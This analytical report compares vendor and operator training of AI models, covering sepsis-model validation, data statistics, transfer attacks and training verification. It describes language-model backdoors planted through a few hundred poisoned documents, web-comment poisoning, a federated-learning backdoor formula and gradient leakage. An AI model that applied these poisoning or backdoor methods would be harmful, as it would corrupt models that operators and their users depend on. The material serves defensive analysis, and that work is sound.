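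$$\text{AUC}=\Pr\left(s_{\text{sepsis}}>s_{\text{no sepsis}}\right)+\tfrac12\Pr\left(s_{\text{sepsis}}=s_{\text{no sepsis}}\right)$$

Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 stays (HealthDay, *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question*, 2021) at their own hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. The model raised alerts for nearly one in five patients, but only 12% of patients with an alert had sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. It also missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis. Epic disputed the study, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

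Much of the gap probably comes from how sepsis was defined and which inputs the model used, rather than from where it was trained. Epic had trained the model to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, while the Michigan team used a stricter definition and excluded scores from after a clinician had stepped in. The model also counted antibiotics as a sign of sepsis, and doctors often prescribe those because they already suspect an infection. Michigan researchers later suspected that the model was partly picking up doctors' suspicions from the records, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). A hospital that trained its own model with the same target and inputs would have had the same problem.

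The site also mattered, as the first version did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

### Fitting the model to each hospital

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022 that a hospital can fit to its own past patients. Epic reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 for it at three sites. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems that had each fitted it to their own data. This time the results were in line with the vendor's figures, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92. The first version scored 0.65 to 0.84 at the same systems.

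But besides changing where the model is trained, Epic had switched to a different algorithm for the second version and dealt with the earlier criticisms of its method. All four systems had fitted the model locally, so Wong and colleagues couldn't tell how much the local fitting contributed.

Two other evaluations add a little more evidence. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), Dutta, McMurry and colleagues trained the second version on about 250,000 visits to Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group. Epic supplied the design, the list of inputs and the training settings. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), Tuttle, Maas and colleagues tested the general version, which Epic supplies without local fitting, at three other hospitals in the Boston area.

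| Evaluation | Version | AUC for a whole stay | AUC for single predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | Fitted locally | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.75 to 0.85, looking 12 hours ahead |
| Dutta and colleagues | Trained locally | 0.89 | 0.84, looking 8 hours ahead |
| Tuttle and colleagues | General | 0.86 | 0.62, looking 8 hours ahead |

The general version is about as good as the local ones when judged over whole stays, but it looks far worse when judged by single predictions, which the model makes every 15 minutes. Some of that difference probably comes from the method. Tuttle and colleagues calculated the AUC separately for each hour after admission and averaged the results, so simply giving higher scores early in a stay, when most sepsis begins, did not raise the average. They warn against comparing their result directly with the local version's, though they expect that local fitting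 would have improved it.

Results also vary widely with the definition of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues got 0.89 with the definition used in training, but 0.94 and 0.85 with two other official definitions. That range is nearly as wide as the range across the four health systems. A convincing test of local training would compare the general and local versions on the same patients with the same definition, which none of these three teams did.

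The evidence for local testing is much stronger than for local training. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one of the four systems had to set its alarm at a score of 14 and another at 37, even after local fitting. A hospital that copied another's setting could miss many patients or overwhelm its nurses with alerts.

A good AUC doesn't guarantee useful alerts, either. If a model catches a share $q$ of the sepsis cases, wrongly flags a share $f$ of the other patients, and a share $p$ of all patients develop sepsis, then the share of flagged patients who really develop it is

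$$\frac{qp}{qp+f(1-p)}$$

At Michigan, the model flagged 60% of the patients who developed sepsis and 17% of those who didn't. Because only 4.1% of patients developed sepsis, just 13% of flagged patients did. MetroHealth, in Cleveland, had the highest AUC, but sepsis was so rare there that only 20% of flagged patients developed it. In Oregon, the share was 26%, although the AUC was lower, at 0.85.

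Medical regulation affects who can fit the model. Since the end of 2022, US law has let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorise some changes to a medical device in advance. The manufacturer submits a plan that describes the changes, how it will make and test them, and what risks they carry. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, and the FDA's guidance allows them to differ between sites. For software that the FDA regulates as a device, this favours an arrangement like Mass General Brigham's, in which the hospital supplies the data and the vendor supplies the procedure. The manufacturer's plan wouldn't cover a hospital's own redesign of the model.

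### Failures that one site rarely sees

Hospitals have a lot of local data. If about 3% of the visits in Mass General Brigham's training set involved sepsis, as in the later test period, the model learned from more than 7,000 cases. But the electricity company might have records of only ten generator failures, while a vendor might have 3,000 from all its customers.

If a fault causes 5% of failures, there is a 60% chance that none of the company's ten failures came from it, since 0.95¹⁰ is about 0.60. The vendor, with 3,000 failures, would have about 150 examples. The company also can't measure its predictor's accuracy well. If the predictor catches eight of the ten failures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. If the vendor's predictor catches 2,400 of 3,000, the range is 79% to 81%. But the vendor's rate is an average over all its customers, and the rate at this power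 station could be quite different, as Michigan found with Epic's figures.

Some simple statistics show when local data is worth more. Suppose the predictor depends on one number, the average bearing temperature just before a failure, and individual failures vary around that average with a standard deviation σ of 10°C. Let n be the company's number of failures, N the vendor's, and δ the difference between the company's true average and the average over all customers. The typical errors are

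$$\text{local}=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n},\qquad \text{pooled}=\sqrt{\delta^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{N}}$$

With ten failures, the local error is about 3.2°C. The pooled error is almost exactly δ, because N is so large. The pooled figure is therefore more accurate than the local one if the company's generators differ from the average by 2°C, but less accurate if they differ by 6°C. With 1,000 local failures, the local error would drop to 0.3°C, and the company would rarely need anyone else's records.

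It can also combine the two. If sites typically differ from the overall average by τ, the best simple estimate starts from the pooled average and moves towards the local one by a fraction

$$w=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2/n}$$

With τ at 4°C, w is 0.62 and the typical error falls to about 2.5°C, compared with 3.2°C using the local data alone and 4°C using the pooled data alone. Fine-tuning a vendor's model on the company's own records similarly combines pooled and local data, though nobody can calculate the right mixture as exactly for a large model.

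The company has years of readings from generators that were working normally. It can train a model on those to raise an alarm when a machine departs from its normal behavior, without any examples of failure. Such a model can't identify which departures are dangerous, and records of other companies' failures would help with that. Companies can sometimes learn from each other's records without handing over the raw data, because in federated learning each one trains locally and shares only changes to the weights.

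### Companies that trained their own language models

Most of the recent evidence on language models comes from companies describing their own projects. Ben Lorica, who writes a newsletter on AI, collected several of these accounts. The figures below are self-reported, and companies whose projects failed have less reason to talk about them.

Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and news information, began with commercial models and light fine-tuning with LoRA. According to *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026), the models got better at the tasks they were trained on and worse at others. The company then took an open-weight Qwen model, continued its base training on 200 billion tokens, and trained it further in several stages. Its chief technology officer says computing for the final run cost less than $450,000, while the whole two-year effort cost about $40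 million. The project needed about 30 scientists and engineers. It could also draw on more than 3,000 legal and tax experts, and on tests that showed whether the model was improving in law while getting worse elsewhere.

Even so, the model handles only 5% to 10% of the work in the company's legal assistant, mostly reading large collections of contracts. Commercial models and smaller ones do the rest.

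C3 AI, a business software company, trained its own models because its programmers use an in-house system that doesn't appear in public training data. A model given only relevant documents to look up passed 11% of C3's own coding test. Adding agents and tools brought leading models to around 60%, but each answer took about two minutes. C3 has now trained five generations of models, starting again as better open-weight models came out.

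Reddit says that the customised model it trained through Amazon's Nova Forge misses fewer threats in moderation. If Reddit is right, the gain came from its data and its knowledge of its own community, since it used a vendor's machines and base model.

The electricity company's fault codes are a bit like C3's in-house system, so a general model may well handle them badly. But 10,000 notes of 500 tokens each come to only 5 million tokens, 1/40,000 of what Thomson Reuters used, so the realistic choices are light fine-tuning, which may weaken the model's other skills, or letting a general model look up the notes. I expect lookup to be enough for most questions, but C3's 11% is a good reason to test it first.

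### Studying a product that anyone can buy

Local training could plausibly make models harder to attack. If a vendor sells the same model to everyone, an attacker can buy a copy, try thousands of tricks on it in private, and then attack every customer with the ones that work. To fool a model that only one company has, an attacker must either steal it or practise on the live system, where a failed attempt may raise an alarm.

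The security company Cylance made a malware detector that used a neural network to judge whether a program was malicious. In 2019 two researchers at Skylight Cyber, an Australian security company, reverse-engineered it. According to Packt Hub, they chose it because it was a leading product and publicly available. They found that the detector relied heavily on the strings of text inside a file and was strongly biased in favour of one video game. When they appended selected strings to a malicious file, without rewriting the malware itself, the detector usually passed the file as safe.

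The researchers claim, in a summary reproduced by the AI Incident Database, that the attack succeeded with all ten leading malicious programs of May 2019 and close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. Cylance found a 50% success rate in its internal tests, according to the CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019). The center, which publishes warnings about software flaws, considered the attack easy at either rate.

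The same case also shows an advantage of a shared product. Cylance learned of the flaw on 18 July and sent customers an automatic fix by 21 July. Outside researchers have little reason to study a model that only one electricity company uses, so a similar bias could remain there for years until an attacker found it. Cylance's fix was probably incomplete, though. The CERT Coordination Center thought the remaining features almost certainly still allowed tampering, and it expected the researchers' method to work on other companies' detectors.

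### Attacks that carry over to other models

An attacker who can't get the company's model can train a substitute, find inputs that fool it, and hope that they also fool the real one. How often this works depends on how similar the models are and how many attempts the attacker gets.

Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, trained 60 models to recognise manipulated pictures of faces. There was one model for each combination of six network designs, two kinds of earlier training and five sets of training pictures. For each model, the researchers altered 2,000 fake pictures so that the model would classify them as real, changing no colour value by more than about 3% of its range. They then tested the other 59 models on the altered pictures.

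With a single substitute model, one attack method fooled another detector 7.21% of the time on average, and a second method 19.52%. Those rates would discourage an attacker who gets one try. But when the researchers counted a picture as a success if any of its 60 to 80 versions worked, the rate rose to 64.48%, even though they excluded substitutes with the target's design or its full set of training pictures. Someone uploading fakes to a website could perhaps try every version, but someone falsifying a generator's readings would probably set off an alarm first.

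Attacks succeeded much more often when the models were similar. With the first method, sharing a network design raised the success rate by about 22 percentage points. With the second, sharing the earlier training raised it by 21 points and sharing the training pictures raised it by 19. An operator that fine-tunes a popular open-weight model keeps its design and earlier training, so the customised model may be much less unusual than it looks. The electricity company's failure predictor, trained from scratch on its own records, would give an attacker less to copy.

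Other experiments found much higher rates. In *Defense That Attacks* (2025), pictures altered to fool ordinary image models cut the accuracy of other ordinary models to 32.88%. The researchers allowed larger changes to the pictures, which partly explains the difference. Pictures that fooled models trained to resist such attacks fooled other models more often, which made the resistant models better substitutes. An attacker can therefore use one operator's published defences against another operator.

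All these experiments used pictures, where an attacker can adjust every pixel. Sensor readings have to remain physically plausible, and the attacker needs a way to change them. Keeping the predictor private is a useful extra barrier, but the company would lose that barrier if a departing engineer took a copy of the weights.

### How much poisoned data an attacker needs

An attacker can also poison the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that for some backdoors, a larger dataset doesn't dilute the poison's effect.

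The researchers trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, normally on 20 tokens of text per weight. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data and trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The backdoor worked if the model produced gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally otherwise.

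The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. A likely reason is that ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it does little to change what the model learns from the poisoned documents.

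The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion weights to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack.

These results are limited because the backdoors were simple and the largest model was small by the standards of 2026. Further clean training gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch languages. The researchers also didn't test whether backdoors from base training survive realistic safety training.

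An attacker who only wants to make a model worse faces a different problem. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that this general damage depends on the share of corrupted text, ε, roughly as

$$\frac{P_{\text{poisoned}}}{P_{\text{clean}}}-1\approx c\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

where P measures how badly the model predicts clean text, and c and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. More clean data therefore does protect against this kind of attack.

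### Getting into the company's records or the vendor's

Whether the company's own records are safer than a vendor's pool depends on who can write to each. The most open collection of all is the web, from which language models get most of their base training. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment posted on a random web page would end up in training data. They found comment sections on 3.4% of pages. Of the comments they simulated there, 71.9% survived the extraction of text, and 5.5% of those survived the filters:

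$$0.034\times0.719\times0.055\approx0.0013$$

At that rate, an attacker would have to target about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the data, which automated software could manage. But 250 comments might not be enough, because their comments averaged fewer than 40 words, while the documents in the gibberish experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. In separate tests, they trained models on text favouring one company over a rival. Later instruction training removed more of the bias from larger models. A model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the effect, and one with 709 million kept less than 15%.

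A contractor who writes repair notes could plant false ones in the electricity company's maintenance system, which outsiders can't post to. But 250 false notes would be 2.5% of the company's 10,000, enough that a supervisor might notice. If a vendor trained one shared model on 10,000 notes from each of 500 companies, the same 250 would be 0.005% of the data. The attacker could also submit them through whichever company checked its notes least carefully. If each company independently had a 1% chance of employing a contractor willing to do this, there would be about a 99% chance that at least one of the 500 did.

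The vendor could limit this danger by training a separate model for each customer or by screening each customer's notes, and it could afford better screening than most customers could. But it would have to catch a few hundred bad notes among 5 million, and missing them could affect all 500 companies.

For the failure predictor, the company's small dataset is a weakness. Someone who relabelled three of its ten failures as normal operation would corrupt 30% of its failure examples, while the same three changes would corrupt 0.1% of the vendor's. The company's engineers can catch this by checking all ten records by hand against the repair invoices, which would take perhaps a day.

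## Arrangements that divide training between vendor and operator

An operator and a vendor can divide the training between them. Their contract can settle separately where the training happens, who does the work and who controls the result. People who favour dividing the work point out that the best reasons for using a vendor concern skill and computing power, while the best reasons for avoiding one concern data and control. A good arrangement might therefore address both sets of reasons.

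Vendor staff can train the model inside the operator's building. Several operators can train separately and share only changes to the weights. Special hardware can shield a training job from the machine's owner. An operator can also have someone else train the model and then check that they followed the agreed procedure.

### Vendor staff inside the operator's walls

MIT Technology Review (2026) reported in March that the US defence department had discussed a plan for AI companies to train military versions of their models on classified data, such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. Models already answered questions about classified material but hadn't been trained on it. Earlier training contracts covered only older image-recognition models and commercially available data, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*.

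Under the plan, a copy of the vendor's model would be trained in a data centre accredited for classified work. The department would keep ownership of the data, and the vendor's employees would see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance. Before using any classified data, the department would test how well the models do with unclassified data such as commercial satellite pictures. This account comes from one official who spoke on background, and the department didn't comment.

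The arrangement mainly protects the data from weaknesses in the vendor's own systems, since an intruder there can't steal records that never reach the vendor's storage. But owning the data doesn't settle who may keep the trained weights, which can memorise some of it. Even a LoRA file of a few megabytes could contain secrets, so a strict version of the plan would have to keep the weights, checkpoints and logs in the building permanently. The vendor then couldn't study a failure from its own offices, and someone would have to repeat the training in the building whenever the vendor released a better base model.

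Training in an isolated, accredited data centre protects much less against tampering. A vendor's engineer can plant a backdoor in the model there as easily as anywhere else, and the base model may already contain one. Isolation makes it harder for an attacker to send the trigger, but if the model reads intercepted messages, an adversary who writes those messages could include the trigger in them.

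Aalok Mehta, who used to lead AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, worries that a model shared across the whole Defense Department could reveal secrets to staff without the right clearance, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*. The secrets probably wouldn't reach the public, because only the military would use these models. Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, says that too much data endangers security and too little makes the AI less effective. The News International's *Can AI protect classified data?* reports her view and the usual alternative to training on records, which is to have the model look them up.

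The department has since expanded its use of commercial models, but the announcements concern running them:

- In May 2026 it agreed with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their AI on networks for secret and more restricted information, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026).
- In July two companies announced an AI cloud inside accredited data centres for intelligence and defence customers, as Constantin (2026) reported in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*.
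- At the end of August the department gave its staff a military version of ChatGPT for unclassified work. OpenAI doesn't train on the data, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*.

None of this shows that anyone has trained a large language model on classified data, though the department would have good reasons not to disclose it if someone had.

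But vendors' engineers already work closely with the Pentagon. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. In July 2025, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each signed a deal worth up to $200 million to build prototypes for the armed forces. One researcher who read the terms told Biddle that the engineers work "in lockstep" with the Pentagon.

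Training on secrets would also make it harder to change vendors. By September the Defense Department had moved about 90% of its classified systems off Anthropic's models, and its technology chief, Emil Michael, called its earlier reliance on a single model a mistake (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). If the department had trained Claude on its own records, it would have had to repeat the training with each replacement. Keeping three vendors' models ready would mean guarding three sets of weights that might reveal the same secrets.

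The electricity company could do something similar on a small scale. It could rent a machine with a few graphics chips, put it in its server room, and pay a vendor's engineer to spend two weeks there fine-tuning a model on the repair notes. The engineer would use the company's laptop and leave with no files. This costs more than uploading the notes to a fine-tuning service, and the company would need another visit for each major retraining. A vendor that keeps its base model secret would also have a reason to refuse, since the weights would be on the company's machine.

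### Federated learning

Federated learning would let several electricity companies train a failure predictor on all their failure records without giving those records to one another or to a vendor. The companies exchange model weights instead. McMahan and colleagues at Google set out the standard method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2017).

A coordinator, perhaps the vendor, sends the current weights to every company. Each company trains them for a while on its own records and sends back the result. The coordinator then averages what it receives, giving more influence to companies with more records:

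$$w_{t+1}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{n}\,w_{t+1}^{(k)}$$

Here K is the number of companies, $n_k$ is the number of records at company k, n is the total number of records, and $w_{t+1}^{(k)}$ is what company k sends back. The coordinator sends out the average and the process repeats.

Take two companies and a single weight that starts at 0.50. Company A has 3,000 records and its training moves the weight to 0.60. Company B has 1,000 records and moves it to 0.40. The new shared weight is

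$$0.75\times0.60+0.25\times0.40=0.55$$

The method suits the failure predictor better than the language model. A predictor with 100,000 weights takes up 0.4 megabytes at four bytes per weight, so a company could send it hundreds of times using little bandwidth. A language model with 32 billion weights takes up 64 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and every company would have to receive and return that much in every round. LoRA would make these transfers much smaller, but each company would still need machines that can train the full model.

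Averaging also favours the typical participant, so a company with an unusual kind of turbine would still want to fine-tune the finished model on its own records.

### What the updates give away

An update can reveal the records behind it. In the example, company A knows its own result and the shared average. If it also knows how many records each company has, it can work out exactly what B sent:

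$$\frac{0.55-0.75\times0.60}{0.25}=0.40$$

From an update, an attacker can sometimes recover the data. Zhu, Liu and Han showed how in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019), where they reconstructed pictures and text from the gradients that participants share. The attacker starts with a made-up record, calculates the gradient it would have produced, and adjusts the record until that gradient matches the real one:

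$$\hat x=\underset{x}{\arg\min}\,\bigl\lVert\nabla_w\mathcal L\bigl(F_w(x),z\bigr)-g\bigr\rVert^2$$

Here g is the gradient the attacker observed and z is the correct answer for the record, which the attacker can guess or search for in the same way. Reconstruction is easiest when g comes from one record or a few. If a company trains for many steps on hundreds of records before sending anything, the effects of individual records are much harder to separate. But a dishonest coordinator could send each company weights designed to capture individual records, much as Feng and Tramèr's attacker did with a base model.

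Companies can hide their individual updates from the coordinator with secure aggregation, which Bonawitz and colleagues described in 2017. Each pair of companies agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. The coordinator receives numbers that look meaningless, but the random parts cancel when it adds them up. If there are only two companies, this can't hide their updates from each other, because each can subtract its own from the total. With 500 companies, the total reveals far less about any one of them.

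The finished model may still have memorised records, and every participant has a copy. If that matters, the companies can add noise, as in differential privacy, but this makes the model somewhat less accurate.

### One dishonest participant

A participant can poison the shared model without touching anyone else's records. *How to Backdoor Federated Learning*, by Bagdasaryan, Shmatikov and colleagues, described a simple way to do it. Suppose K companies have equal influence, the shared weights are w, and the attacker wants them to become v. If the honest companies' updates are small, the attacker can send

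$$w+K(v-w)$$

Averaging divides the exaggerated change by K, which leaves the shared model close to v. In the paper's experiments, an attacker who took part in a single round could make the shared model perform the hidden task perfectly.

With 500 companies, an attacker who wants to move a weight from 0.55 to 0.75 has to send 100.55. The coordinator can easily spot that number, or cap how far any company may move the weights. A cap limits the attacker to 1/500 of the permitted change in each round. But the attacker can keep pushing in the same direction for many rounds, and the honest companies' records contain no examples of the trigger that would directly correct the change. The attacker could also claim to have more records than it does, which would increase its influence unless someone checked.

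Secure aggregation makes this harder to prevent, because the coordinator can't see who sent what. Extra cryptography can prove that each hidden update is within the cap, but not that it came from genuine records. The coordinator might instead discard updates that look unlike the rest, but that would sometimes exclude the update of an honest company that has just seen a rare bearing failure, and rare failures are the main reason for these companies to cooperate.

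### How attestation releases a key

Data normally has to be readable in a machine's memory while a program works on it, so whoever controls the machine can read it. Confidential computing addresses this with processors that can set aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the machine's operating system can't read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains how to use these environments to run a model when the model's owner, the data's owner, and the company providing the machines don't trust one another.

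Attestation connects the protected area to the keys that unlock the model. The process goes roughly like this:

1. The model's owner encrypts the weights and lists digital fingerprints of the programs that may use them.
2. The machine starts a program in the protected area. The hardware takes fingerprints of that program, the operating system and the start-up process.
3. The hardware signs a statement of those fingerprints with a key that outsiders shouldn't be able to obtain.
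4. A key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with the owner's list. If they match, it sends the key that decrypts the weights.
5. The data's owner can make a similar check before sending any data.

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* divides the responsibilities among more parties:

| Party | What the others rely on it to do | What it shouldn't be able to obtain |
|---|---|---|
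| Model provider | Define the approved program and protect the weights | The customer's systems, stored data and logs |
| Customer that owns the data | Decide which data enters and what the system may log | Unencrypted weights or model keys |
| Operator of the machines | Start the system correctly and keep it available | Unencrypted weights, keys or memory |
| Supplier of the security software | Measure programs correctly and fix flaws | Model keys, unless it runs the key service |
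| Authority that releases keys | Apply the agreed rules and keep an audit record | Routine control of the machines |

The design protects against an administrator who reads memory or copies the weights from a disk. NVIDIA lists threats that the design doesn't protect against, including a malicious program image from the model provider, flaws in the approved program, an application that logs the customer's data, a corrupt administrator of the key service, and physical attacks. The operator of the machines can also switch them off.

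The malicious program matters most to a customer that distrusts the vendor. A fingerprint identifies a program but doesn't show whether the program is malicious. If the vendor's approved software secretly copied the repair notes to the vendor, its fingerprint would still match. NVIDIA thinks the parties can usually agree without reading each other's source code, though it suggests source review or an outside audit for the most sensitive uses. The electricity company would probably need the audit, because it has no other way to know what the approved software does.

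### What changes for training

Both designs are for running models. Pattern Labs and Anthropic explicitly exclude training and fine-tuning, although they note that confidential computing is relevant to those too. The designs would need several changes to support training.

The most awkward question is who should get the key to the trained weights. When a model answers a question, the answer belongs to the customer, but a training run produces weights that combine the vendor's secret base model with traces of the customer's secret data. If the vendor gets the key, it may be able to extract the customer's repair notes, and if the customer gets it, the vendor has given away its model. They could agree to have the key service release the key only to an approved program that answers questions, so that neither ever holds the readable weights. For models with dangerous capabilities, Pattern Labs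 and Anthropic suggest something similar, keeping the weights hidden even from their owner from the start of base training.

Training also produces checkpoints and logs, and the program has to encrypt any that might reveal the data. Engineers change training code often, and each change produces a new fingerprint that the other party has to approve. The program should also fingerprint the training data and include that fingerprint in the signed statement, because otherwise the statement would identify the code that ran but not the data it used.

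Encryption also slows large training jobs, because their chips constantly exchange gradients and the system has to encrypt everything that leaves a chip. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPU* (2024) found that protection slowed typical language-model queries by less than 7%. But *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) found that with four protected chips, each training step took 8 times as long on average, and up to 41.6 times as long for one model.

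At the average eightfold slowdown, a fine-tuning job that normally takes two hours would take 16, which the electricity company could accept. If the same factor applied to Olmo 3, its 56 days of training would become about 448, which no developer would accept. A job small enough to run on one chip avoids the exchange between chips. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips encrypt the links between them in hardware, and the company claims almost no loss of speed, so the slowdown on current machines may already be less than eightfold.

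### Physical attacks

In 2025, academic researchers published three attacks on confidential computing, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. All three require physical access to the machine. The attacker places a device between the processor and its memory and exploits weaknesses in how the processor encrypts the data it stores there. The equipment cost between about $50 and $1,000. Battering RAM and WireTap worked on an older type of memory, and TEE.fail extended this kind of attack to the newer type used in current servers.

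WireTap and TEE.fail are especially serious because they extracted keys that the hardware uses to sign attestations. Someone with such a key can sign a false attestation, and the key service will then release the secrets to an unprotected machine. TEE.fail showed that this could also undermine NVIDIA's protected graphics chips, because they depend partly on the processor beside them.

Chip manufacturers generally say that their products were not designed to resist such attacks. A customer of a large cloud provider may find this risk tolerable, because an outsider would have to get into a guarded data centre, and a dishonest employee would have to attach a device to the right machine without colleagues noticing. The provider could still carry out an attack, but it would risk its whole business to obtain one customer's repair notes.

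Confidential computing protects a customer's data in the vendor's cloud considerably better than it protects the vendor's secret weights in the customer's power station, because the customer owns the building and can spend months alone with the machine. The RAND report on stolen weights recommends protection against physical attack at its two highest security levels.

### Repeating part of the training elsewhere

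Shielding the data doesn't stop a trainer from tampering with the model. An operator with accounts at several cloud providers can look for tampering by having more than one of them run the same training. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea for customers with little or no computing power of their own.

The customer chooses the data, code, settings and starting weights. It divides the training into short, equal runs and sends them to a main provider, which returns the weights after each run. At random, the customer also sends the next run to other providers, with the same starting weights, and measures how far apart the returned models are. Honest providers return slightly different weights because hardware and data order introduce some randomness, but short runs keep their models close together. A provider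 that is also teaching the model a backdoor has to move the weights differently, so its model ends up farther from the others.

In one experiment, half of the providers were malicious and each planted its own backdoor. The method correctly identified 99.6% of them. It worked against several kinds of backdoor in image and language models, and with as few as three providers. It also resisted several attackers who knew how it worked. Neural Cleanse, an established detector that inspects only the finished model, failed when the attacker lowered the learning rate while training on the poisoned data.

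The customer can limit the cost by repeating only some of the runs. If it repeats a share p of them across n providers, it pays for roughly $1+p(n-1)$ times the original work. With three providers and p at 10%, the extra cost is 20%. If the main provider tampers with 20 of the runs, the chance that the customer repeats at least one of them is

$$1-0.9^{20}\approx0.88$$

If a provider tampered with only one training run, there would be a 90% chance that the customer didn't repeat that run to check it. Honest training afterwards might weaken the backdoor, so the provider would do best to tamper near the end. The customer should therefore always repeat the last few runs.

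The 99.6% figure depends on some providers being honest and on the malicious ones not cooperating or using identical backdoors. A customer can't fully check these assumptions. If three honest providers all used the same corrupted training library, they would return similar backdoored models, and comparing them would reveal nothing wrong. Jia and colleagues leave backdoors in software and hardware out of scope.

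The method also exposes the data to more companies. To find out whether one provider has tampered with the repair-note model, the electricity company would have to show its notes to at least two other providers. The customer also specifies every setting, so a company that needs a vendor's skill does not get it from this arrangement.

### Keeping a record that someone can check

Two of the same researchers, Jia and Papernot, had proposed with others in 2021 that the trainer should keep evidence of its work. In *Proof-of-Learning*, the trainer saves regular checkpoints along with the settings and the order of the data. A checker picks some of the intervals between checkpoints, starts from the earlier one and repeats the steps. If $W_{t+k}$ is the checkpoint the trainer saved and $W'_{t+k}$ is what the checker gets, the interval passes when

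$$\lVert W'_{t+k}-W_{t+k}\rVert\le\delta$$

The tolerance δ allows for legitimate differences between machines, but it can also let a forged record pass. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2022 that forging a record that passed the check could take less work than real training. The forger slightly altered data so that it seemed to lead from one checkpoint to the next. Fang and colleagues described further ways to forge a record in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023), and doubted that anyone could prove such a scheme secure without understanding training better.

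These attacks are most damaging in disputes over who trained a model, which the method was designed to settle. An operator that supplies the training data can keep its own copy, so the checker would notice if the vendor substituted altered records. But the vendor could still use the tolerance to push the weights slightly towards a backdoor in every interval, and these changes could add up over 1,000 intervals.

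### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof can show that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing its secret inputs. To use one for training, the vendor first publishes cryptographic commitments to the data and the starting weights. A commitment works like a sealed envelope, because it hides the contents but the vendor can't change them later. The vendor then proves that every training step followed the agreed rule, for example

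$$W_{t+1}=W_t-\eta\,\nabla\mathcal L(W_t;B_t)$$

where $B_t$ is the batch of examples that the rule selects for that step. The operator checks the proof without seeing the vendor's weights or redoing the work. The calculation uses exact arithmetic, so there is no tolerance to exploit, and the operator doesn't need an honest second provider.

Proofs of training are slow to produce. Kaizen, a system described in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh et al., 2024), took about 15 minutes to prove each training step for an image model with 10 million weights and 16 pictures in each batch. At that speed, 10,000 steps would take 104 days to prove and would cover a set of 50,000 pictures only about three times. Checking the proof took only 130 milliseconds, however long the training had been.

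Other designs are faster. zkDL, from 2023, took less than a second to prove a training step for a network of the same size, using a graphics chip. In 2025, zkLoRA reported proofs for LoRA fine-tuning of Llama models with up to 13 billion weights, more than 1,000 times the size of Kaizen's network. LoRA helps because the proof has fewer updates to cover.

The electricity company's fine-tuning run would take about 1,875 steps if the model went through the 10,000 notes three times in batches of 16. Proving the run would take about 31 hours at one minute per step, or nearly 20 days at 15 minutes per step. A company might pay for the 31 hours if it badly distrusted the vendor. Nobody could afford to prove the base training of a leading language model this way, because that training takes vastly more computation.

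### A correct procedure can still produce a bad model

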